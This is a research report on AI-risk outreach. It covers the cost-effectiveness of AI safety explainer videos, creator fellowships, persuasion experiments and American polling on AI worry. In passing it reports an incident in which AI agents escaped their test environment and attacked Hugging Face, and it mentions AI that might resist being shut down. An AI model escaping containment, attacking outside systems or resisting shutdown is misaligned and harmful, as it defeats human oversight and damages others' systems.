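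Some fellows started from topics other than extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI through its effects on work. About 70 per cent of her audience are women, and it includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora who might not otherwise hear from anyone in AI safety. Frame's content rule allowed other topics, so not all of its 7 million views were of videos making the argument about loss of control.

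That total averages about 27,000 views per piece, but a few hits could account for most of it. Frame also reports that many fellows' audiences grew to between two and twelve times their previous size, but doesn't give their starting sizes. About 60 per cent of the fellows later received money or contracts from organisations such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, so people in the field evidently valued their work. The co-founder's main lesson was to focus on inputs, such as making more videos and testing more ideas, because outcomes would follow. That is sensible advice for creators, since nobody can predict a hit, but funders can't judge from the number of videos whether viewers learned anything.

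Plz Don't Kill Us was looser. Its organisers, the writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, sent home anyone who missed a day, but they tried hard to persuade participants that they didn't have to mention AI, because they thought obligatory messages would sound forced. They wanted people with loyal audiences who might raise the subject when they chose, and whom the organisers could call on in future. Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and used to post mostly about hair, make-up and fashion, did make a video about the attack on Hugging Face.

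The most-watched video on the programme's feed was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend, and most participants had no hit. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made that argument. Living for a month with people who share a belief probably influences participants somewhat, even if nobody pressures them. CJ the X, a video essayist and mentor on the programme, suspected that it could reach only people who already agreed with its founders, because it had no moral argument aimed at the left or the right. keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI, hoped the programme would produce more views per dollar than advertising, but the organisers had not done a full review when Transformer's article appeared.

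Frame ran a second cohort of 14 people from 7 September to 15 November 2026, which is too recent for much evidence of results. *Meet the fellows* lists several who were to work with AI safety organisations and present their research to the public. This gives the researchers a professional communicator, who in turn can have experts check the script. But Frame recruited outsiders partly because audiences trust them more than they trust the AI safety world, and that trust may be harder to keep when they work inside one of its organisations.

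The Center for AI Safety has also approached people who are famous online. On 3 October 2026 it supported the launch of Team Human, a campaign in which creators with a combined 300 million subscribers called for a global slowdown in AI development. The audience is far smaller than that figure, because many people subscribe to several of these channels and most subscribers will not watch any particular video. The same day, the Center and its partner announced the winners of a songwriting contest about life with AI. First prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines make art, and third prize to a song about building something we can no longer control.

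## How many people do explainer videos reach, and at what cost?

The most successful videos about AI risk have attracted several hours of viewing per dollar spent, while a dollar of advertising buys less than ten minutes. The videos' makers know far less about what viewers did afterwards, and disagree about whether viewing time is the right measure.

The number of people reached is also uncertain, because YouTube counts views, not people. By December 2025, the two long videos from 80,000 Hours had 11.6 million views between them, but anyone who watched both counts at least twice. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, writes in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that he has the impression from talking to viewers that they tend to subscribe to all the channels on the subject. If he is right, adding up the channels' views greatly overstates their audience.

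### What a dollar buys

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published the main attempt to compare the channels' costs. Its subtitle, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, refers to a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good a donation does. Chen's organisation, Manifund, had already funded AI safety videos and was considering funding more, so it had a reason to hope for good results but also needed accurate ones to decide what to fund.

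Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. To estimate viewer-minutes, Abramovitch wrote a program that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He multiplied the two and assumed that the average viewer watched 33 per cent of each video, a figure he got from talking to creators. Where creators sent him their own viewing data, he used that instead.

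Abramovitch counted the value of people's time as a cost, as well as the cash they spent. Drew Spartz had spent about $100,000 on his channel, Species, and Abramovitch added another $100,000 for a year of his work. He did this even for people who paid themselves nothing, since a creator could otherwise look efficient by living off savings. He then subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years but earned back $500,000.

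*Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute short film about superintelligence, illustrates the calculation. It had 507,000 views when a reader of the study worked out its figures. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total was about 4.56 million viewer-minutes (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). The reader used the $20,000 prize the film won as a stand-in for its cost, which gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the true cost was twice as high, the result would be 114.

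Michael Dickens, another reader, used the study's data to calculate each channel's views per dollar. The minutes in the table are approximate. The minutes for Robert Miles and Trazzi's TikTok account match numbers in the study or its comments, and the rest are calculated from Dickens's scores, which combine views with minutes.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
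| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 350 |
| Species (Drew Spartz) | 35 | 340 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi, YouTube) | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 18 |

Even the lowest figures are better than those for advertising. Abramovitch estimated that YouTube charges about 3 cents to show someone 15 seconds of a promoted video, or roughly eight minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement costs about the same per minute of viewing. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar.

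Some of the entries were badly wrong, though. Trazzi pointed out that people had spent about 4.15 million minutes on his TikTok clips, roughly ten times the study's estimate. Even with Abramovitch's figure of $26,000 for Trazzi's costs, this gives 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18. The Future of Life Institute's entry counted 17 million views from its whole channel, including 12 million for three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. But the $500,000 cost appears to cover only its podcast, which had about 1 million views. Abramovitch agreed that this entry was very uncertain.

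Miles objected too. Abramovitch had assumed that Miles's work cost $100,000 a year for ten years, and had credited him with 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that his channel had 46 million, his videos for Computerphile had roughly another 97 million, and he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Those numbers would make him at least 12 times as cost-effective as the study suggested. But the $300,000 excludes most of the value of his own time, which Abramovitch counted for everybody, and Computerphile presumably had costs of its own. Miles produced between 46 and 480 viewer-minutes per dollar, depending on which costs and videos we include.

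### Whose minutes count for more

A minute spent on a careful explanation may be worth more than a minute spent on a joke, and a future researcher may matter more to a funder than someone who will never think about AI again. Abramovitch therefore multiplied viewer-minutes by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message) ÷ dollars spent

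Audience quality is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world, and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2, because people with internet access and time to watch videos are better off than average.

Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important point across, compared with the average Robert Miles video. A rater who values two minutes of a video as much as one minute of Miles's should give it 0.5. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the rater wants viewers to hear. A funder who most wants people to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video supporting a pause and −1 to one urging companies to speed up.

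Abramovitch chose the weights himself after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen and others. He concluded that good channels produced around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and that Species and Cognitive Revolution were among the best. He published the spreadsheet so that readers could put in their own weights.

The order can change a lot when they do. Without weights, the film *Writing Doom* gets 228 minutes per dollar, about seven times Miles's 32. Miles had a total weight of 12, all of it from his audience, which raises his figure to about 380. If we give *Writing Doom* weights of 2 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, they multiply to 1, so the film stays at 228 and ranks below Miles. If we then halve Miles's audience weight to 6, his figure drops to about 190 and the film ranks above him.

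That 12 came from the informal survey in which people thought of Miles first. Abramovitch asked only about 50 people, three of whom credited the videos with their careers in AI safety. He met most of the 50 at social events and at Mox, a San Francisco venue that attracts people interested in AI safety, and he accepts that this biased the sample. Trazzi added that for most of the previous eight years Miles had been almost the only person making such videos. The survey is decent evidence that Miles helped bring some people into the field, but it reveals little about his average viewer, who is much less likely to spend time at Mox.

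Trazzi's YouTube channel had received a total weight of 0.2 and his TikTok account 0.1. His own estimates were 2.7 and 1. He had an interest in a better score, but he also had a good argument. Cognitive Revolution had republished one of his interviews, yet its weight was 12 times his channel's. Abramovitch replied that much of Trazzi's output was clips from other people's podcasts, which he thought conveyed the message poorly. That may be a fair criticism of the TikTok account, but it doesn't explain the low score for full-length interviews.

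Even Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about whether to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has heads of state among its fans. Chen wanted to include him, but Abramovitch left him out because few of the episodes were about AI safety. A tenfold disagreement over a weight is enough to reverse most of the differences in the table, so the weights can't show which channel is best. Chen was fairly relaxed about this and wrote that "it's good to have some made-up numbers". The weights can still help funders see what their own priorities imply.

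### Long videos or more viewers?

Counting minutes treats one person who watches for an hour as equal to 60 people who watch for a minute each. Dickens thought this was a mistake, because the first minute someone spends on a new idea probably matters far more than the hundredth. If we count views instead, Trazzi's TikTok account moves from last place to first. But AI in Context and Species are close to the top on either measure, so the case for them doesn't depend much on which one we use.

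Abramovitch asked readers when they had last taken action because of a video of a minute or less. Another reader had said they would rather 100 million people watched a two-minute introduction than 4 million watched for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He therefore values a minute of the long video at least about 60 per cent as much as a minute of the short one, a much smaller discount than Dickens had in mind.

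Advertisers have money at stake, so the prices they pay offer some evidence of how much a video's length matters. Spartz said that views of short clips were worth between a tenth and a hundredth as much as views of longer videos, because short-form creators find it hard to get their audience to buy or join anything. But his own 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. That fits Dickens's view that each extra minute is worth less than the one before. Advertising revenue is only a rough guide, since it depends on how many advertisements YouTube decides to show, and persuading someone to buy a product is different from persuading them to worry about extinction.

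Short clips might also work indirectly. One reader argued that someone who watches a 45-second clip will see more videos on the subject because TikTok or YouTube will recommend them, while people who choose a long podcast on AI risk may already be convinced. If so, a clip could be valuable even if nobody acts on it directly, but that value would be counted in the figures for whichever channel the viewer watched next.

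Dickens suggested valuing each view by the logarithm of the minutes watched, as a compromise. Someone who watched for 100 minutes would count twice as much as someone who watched for ten, instead of ten times as much. He soon doubted whether anyone could calculate this, because it requires knowing how long each person watched, and creators may see only averages.

Viewing minutes are also easy to overstate by accident. Trazzi noticed that some podcasts bought views through advertising, and cited a video with 20,000 views but only 50 likes. Abramovitch answered that the costs already included the advertising. This accounts for the advertising correctly if he has a creator's real viewing data. But if he assumes that everyone watches a third of a two-hour podcast, a viewer who cost 3 cents and left after 15 seconds counts as 40 minutes of viewing, and a dollar appears to buy more than 1,300 minutes.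 People watched an average of 12 per cent of Trazzi's own most popular podcasts, so the assumption overstates viewing time for long podcasts even without advertising.

### High budgets and the next dollar

Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the study but ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness, with or without the quality weights. It had spent almost $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. Trazzi found the ranking surprising for a channel with such polished animation. Abramovitch replied that he was dividing by dollars, so a channel that spends that much scores low unless its audience is correspondingly large.

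This is reasonable, and an expensive video can still do well. AI in Context spent over $100,000 on its first video, compared with perhaps $10,000 to $20,000 for a typical video elsewhere, and still ranked near the top. But the study compares money already spent with views up to one date. Cartoons that explain a basic idea may attract new viewers for years, and the formula leaves out those later views.

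Creators also wanted credit for future growth. Liron Shapira, whose *Doom Debates* did badly on every version of the ranking, wanted it to include the chance that the show would keep growing exponentially and become very influential. Dickens, whose own calculations had put the show last, thought most of its value lay in that chance. Shapira added that the same method would have given the chipmaker Nvidia a low score in its first year. Abramovitch thought every creator would claim to be about to grow quickly, so it was fairer to measure what they had already achieved. He is right for a ranking of past results, but a funder deciding where to put new money has to guess at growth, even if the applicants are biased.

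Abramovitch accepted that his averages do not show what an extra dollar would buy, and the difference can be large. 80,000 Hours spent slightly more on its Grok video than on its previous video, *AI 2027*, but got less than a third of the viewing time. 80,000 Hours (2025) puts the cost of the *AI 2027* video at about $160,000, including staff time, and by December 2025 it had 1.4 million hours of viewing, or about 525 minutes per dollar. The Grok video cost about $174,000 and had 419,000 hours, or about 145 minutes per dollar. A member of the team had warned in September that such a drop was likely, since luck as well as quality probably explains a first video that does so well.

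A new creator is an even riskier investment. The study covers only channels that were still running and had some audience, so it leaves out people who gave up. Mox nevertheless used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its announcement of a paid fellowship for "emerging AI safety communicators", in which twenty fellows were to work on videos full-time for three months. That figure is close to the average for the established channels in the table, so it gives a funder very little information about how twenty beginners would do.

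Abramovitch said his estimates should not cause large shifts in funding, and he planned to extend them to podcasts, books and articles. In November 2026, the text of the study still contained no revised ranking.

### What viewers did next

Several readers thought that better viewing figures would still not show what the videos achieved. One compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the people who avoid malaria. Lucia objected that the study measured consumption and not change in the world, and suggested tracking whether viewers clicked on links, donated or spoke to policymakers. Percy, who makes interactive videos that ask the viewer questions, said the study should have been titled "What is the cost per view of AI Safety YouTubers?"

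Abramovitch largely agreed about the goal. He said that funders really want serious thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government, and that he used viewer-minutes as an imperfect proxy for these. But a proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the real goal, and the best-documented case suggests that viewer-minutes may not.

In May 2025, a video from a little-known YouTube channel, Siliconversations, urged viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a ControlAI tool that took 17 seconds. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. Trazzi says a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails, or less than one per 700 views. He thinks the smaller channel did better because its entire video was about sending the email.

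Trazzi got the comparison from people at the organisations involved. Some viewers may have sent several emails, and the smaller channel's audience may have been unusually keen, but these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what a video asks, with further weights for originality and for covering what other videos leave out. He admitted that this could be short-sighted, because a video might be the first step towards a career change that takes years.

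Getting a viewer to email a legislator is also a modest achievement. By lgonza's estimate, constituents' emails alone won few of the signatures on ControlAI's British statement. A channel that focused on generating emails could therefore score very well on Trazzi's measure and still have little effect on legislators.

There are fewer figures on what else viewers did. One of Trazzi's TikTok clips had 1.4 million views and gained him 11,000 followers, or about 8 per 1,000 views. He also says that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy led many people to join PauseAI, but gives no number. No maker seems to have published a count of career changes after a particular video, and the three people in Abramovitch's survey are a poor substitute for one.

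80,000 Hours would be well placed to produce one, because it gives career advice and its videos direct viewers to its website. But in December 2025 it said it had no good data on who was watching or whether their behaviour changed. It guessed that an hour of video was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. The *AI 2027* video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so by that guess the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The charity considers even $33 good value compared with its other programmes.

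Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI check whether traffic to their websites rose after each video. A separate link for each video would be better, since it would show which video each visitor came from. But someone first has to decide what viewers should do on the website, and 80,000 Hours said it wanted them to do something but wasn't sure what.

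## Does hearing the case change what people believe or do?

People who have just heard the case for AI risk usually rate the danger higher than before. Researchers have rarely checked whether the change lasts, and the most persuasive messages may not be the best at getting people to act.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that chatbots learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI could.

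*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that audience members took before the event and again afterwards. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. They also rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5, and said how far they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched both sets of answers for 89 of them.

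Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. Agreement with the statement had little room to rise, since 93 per cent agreed beforehand. It reached 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed grew from 73 to 85 per cent.

People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

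| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers ended up more worried than the experts. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points, far more than the average. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. If so, Soares was most convincing to the people least able to judge his argument. But only two experts changed their answers, and people who have heard an argument many times have little reason to react to it again.

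The audience was not typical, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying. Their median estimate before the talk was about 50 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent, but unlike the audience, they had not been told to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

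There was no control group either, such as an audience that heard a talk on something else and answered the same questions. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to raise estimates than if people were as likely to move down as up. That rules out chance, but some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, since they could guess which answers the speaker hoped for when they saw the same questions again. Anonymity should reduce that pressure. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and the results are too favourable if many of them left unconvinced. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show what anyone believed a week later.

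Other before-and-after surveys have the same weakness. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* covers ten surveys of 50 people each. After participants read an article or watched a video about the danger, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. This 6.8-point increase is close to Harvard's 6.4, although the Harvard audience started far higher. The summary's estimate that about half of such an effect would last comes from earlier research, because nobody questioned the 500 participants again.

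Videos did better than articles in those surveys. *AI x-risk in the news* found that a Fox News article raised concern slightly more than a Fox News video did (0.9 points on the survey's scale, compared with 0.7). News items from The Economist and CNN raised it by 1.5 points. The larger effect may be because people trust those outlets more, but the stories presumably differed too.

The most impressive percentages come from asking people whether their own views changed, which is the weakest method because it depends on them accurately remembering what they thought before. In a pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material, and 79 per cent said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks.

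### Which messages work best

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, because groups randomly assigned different messages should otherwise be alike. The most relevant one, run by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, measured willingness to act among 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The group published its analysis plan in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur new to the field, reports the results. On an index of how strongly each harm mobilised people who had read about it, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

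The index seems to give the most effective topic a score of 100 and score the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 means that reading about extinction had a much smaller effect than reading about environmental damage, not that it had no effect. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups, so we can't tell whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign.

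Americans also put extinction last in a different kind of test. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 people four short messages at a time, drawn at random from a set of 18. Each person picked the most and least compelling of the four, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, then children, then weapons of mass destruction. Extinction was last or second to last for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

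The environment was not among the six themes, so the two results don't conflict. But the ranking can't show that even the top message would change anyone's behaviour, because every group saw a message. People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The authors include campaigners who want to build a public movement around everyday harms, so the ranking suited their aims.

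Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that they have no direct evidence that this happens with messages about AI. They count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing opinion, and explain this exception by saying that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

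By that reasoning, messages about losing control of AI should work better once there is a real example to point to. One occurred in the summer of 2026, during a series of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups, held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each line.

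The first script tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

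This fits the Hiroshima explanation well, but Engagious gives no sample size or scores. It also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like something from Hollywood. Different wording or different participants could explain some of the improvement.

The first round still matters for campaigners who, like García Martínez, begin with the authority of famous signatories. Her list includes independent scientists as well as company heads, and she shows it to politicians, so its success in Westminster doesn't contradict the failure with American conservatives. Someone speaking to those voters would probably do better to start with the attack.

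A campaign may be able to win support for AI policies without convincing people that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including a "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to the general idea of "more regulation". Engagious also tested an optimistic script presenting the other side's case. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy, though a real opponent of regulation might have written a more convincing script.

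Researchers have tested video less than wording. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in international relations that presented the same kind of material as an AI-generated video, long text, long text with pictures or a short summary. The video shifted policy preferences no more than the plain long text, and slightly less than the text with pictures. The subject wasn't AI risk, and people probably wouldn't choose to watch an AI-generated video as they chose to watch *AI 2027*. Still, the result gives video makers a reason to check whether their work persuades better than an article would.

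None of these experiments tested a popular explainer video about AI risk. Cost is not a good reason to leave such videos untested. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for experiments in Britain and the United States, less than a tenth of what the *AI 2027* video cost. Paying people to watch a long video would cost more than paying them to read a page, but a funder could probably find out whether a video changes minds for much less than it would cost to make another.

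### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Biased software, fake pornography and misinformation already have victims, whereas extinction from AI is still hypothetical. Newspapers have limited space, and legislatures have time for few laws on any one subject. If superintelligence takes up that space and time, people whom AI already harms have to wait, and politicians often find them easy to ignore. The delay would also suit AI companies, because rules for future systems would not restrict the products they sell today. Critics can make this case without claiming that extinction is impossible.

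The public seems to weigh AI risk against other causes. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 26 per cent of people disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason was that something else mattered more, and many of the people who gave this reason mentioned climate change. These answers don't show, however, that hearing about one danger makes people care less about another.

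Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that any difference between groups would come from the content and not the writing.

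Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This counts against the idea that people simply shut out messages about death.

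Concern about present harms mostly did not decline. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses that some were bound to look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The fall may have been a fluke, but it makes their evidence less clear-cut than their title. Hoes was more cautious in a statement from the University of Zurich,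 saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

The experiments answer only part of the objection that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as bias. Readers can rate both dangers as serious, but a newspaper has limited space, and a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. Critics are also worried about years of coverage, while Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw five headlines once. A study of newsrooms would have to check whether articles about bias become rarer when articles about extinction become more common. For legislators, the equivalent would be a count of hearings and bills. Superintelligence can't have displaced much in the United Nations consultation that CeSIA examined, because hardly any submissions mentioned it.

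Transformer reports that some people who fear extinction from AI long resisted talking about jobs or surveillance, in case these pushed extinction out of legislation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that rules such as independent audits and safety tests before release, though prompted by everyday harms, can later help prevent larger ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Instagram had shown harmful content to Molly Russell, a girl whose death helped bring about the Act, which covered far more than her case.

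But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could end with age limits on chatbots and nothing more. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers won't test whether it would resist being shut down, unless the law requires it. Someone would still have to argue for that requirement, which could be hard if the campaign had never mentioned loss of control.

### From worry to action

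*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American survey data from 2023 that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing its development or banning some systems. But the survey can't show that making someone more worried would change their view of a ban. Even if it would, supporting a ban in a survey takes no effort, so that support may not lead to action.

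The best evidence on whether persuasion gets people to make an effort comes from experiments about other causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling, and then had the same chance to sign. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition page.

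In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the persuasive chatbots raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. The chatbots had a smaller effect on donations. People gave the organisation behind the petition about 8p more from their bonus in the first experiment, and in the second they were 6.1 points more likely to choose it to receive a small sum.

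The researchers also asked people their opinion of each petition before and after the conversation. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Chatbots that concentrated on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions, but in the second experiment this approach was the worst of eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could mix all the methods raised it by 23.7.

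Even the least effective approach worked fairly well, so facts are not useless. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions, and the second only eight approaches, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. But opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

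That would explain why Siliconversations prompted far more emails per view through ControlAI's tool than Rational Animations did. If the smaller channel's viewers were already worried, they needed something to do more than another explanation. A newcomer who has just learned why an off switch might fail probably needs the explanation first. Video makers should decide which audience a video is for, and shouldn't call an explainer a failure because few viewers signed anything afterwards.

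But the petitions had nothing to do with extinction from AI, and the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, whereas viewers at home can simply close the window. Signing a petition is also easier than giving up an afternoon. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The essay treats this as proof that extinction doesn't mobilise people, but it compares a march with a petition. None of the experiments counted letters to legislators, which ControlAI encourages people to send through its tool.

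Nobody seems to have published a randomised study of how legislators respond to the case for AI risk. The closest evidence is a survey of American local officials by Hatz and colleagues, which did not test any messages. Experiments on the public are a doubtful substitute. Their results suggest that extinction is about the worst subject a campaigner could choose, yet well over 100 British legislators have backed ControlAI's statement about it. Most participants in the experiments read a short text on their own, whereas many of the legislators had met someone who could answer their objections.

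## Has public opinion moved, and can communicators take the credit?

Americans became more worried about AI mainly between 2022 and 2023, before most of the organised campaigning began. Many already thought AI could one day threaten humanity, and there is no clear evidence that the share who think so has grown since. But they have come to see AI as a more important issue, and this shift was fastest in the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

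### Worry about AI in general

To track changes in opinion, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question several times. Most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. The Pew Research Center, however, has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

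| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the national figure hardly moved after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the open letter and the statement on extinction followed in spring 2023. The two warnings may have contributed to the rise, but millions of people were also trying a chatbot for the first time.

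Although the total has held steady, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans since 2023. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, who went from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, who dropped by 14 points. Alarming videos might have worried some Democrats, but they are unlikely to have reassured Republicans. Party politics could explain both changes, since Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

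Among people over 30, most of the increase in concern had happened by 2023, but concern among younger adults kept rising and reached 55 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who is slightly uneasy gives the same answer as someone who expects AI to kill them. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). This suggests that people who were already concerned may have become more so.

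Pew's latest survey in the series also ended in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. For the autumn we have to compare different pollsters, which is risky. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view in late September and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In November Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the figures at 67 and 2 per cent, without naming the pollster. Answers were already similar before the dramatic events of the summer. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly (Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026)).

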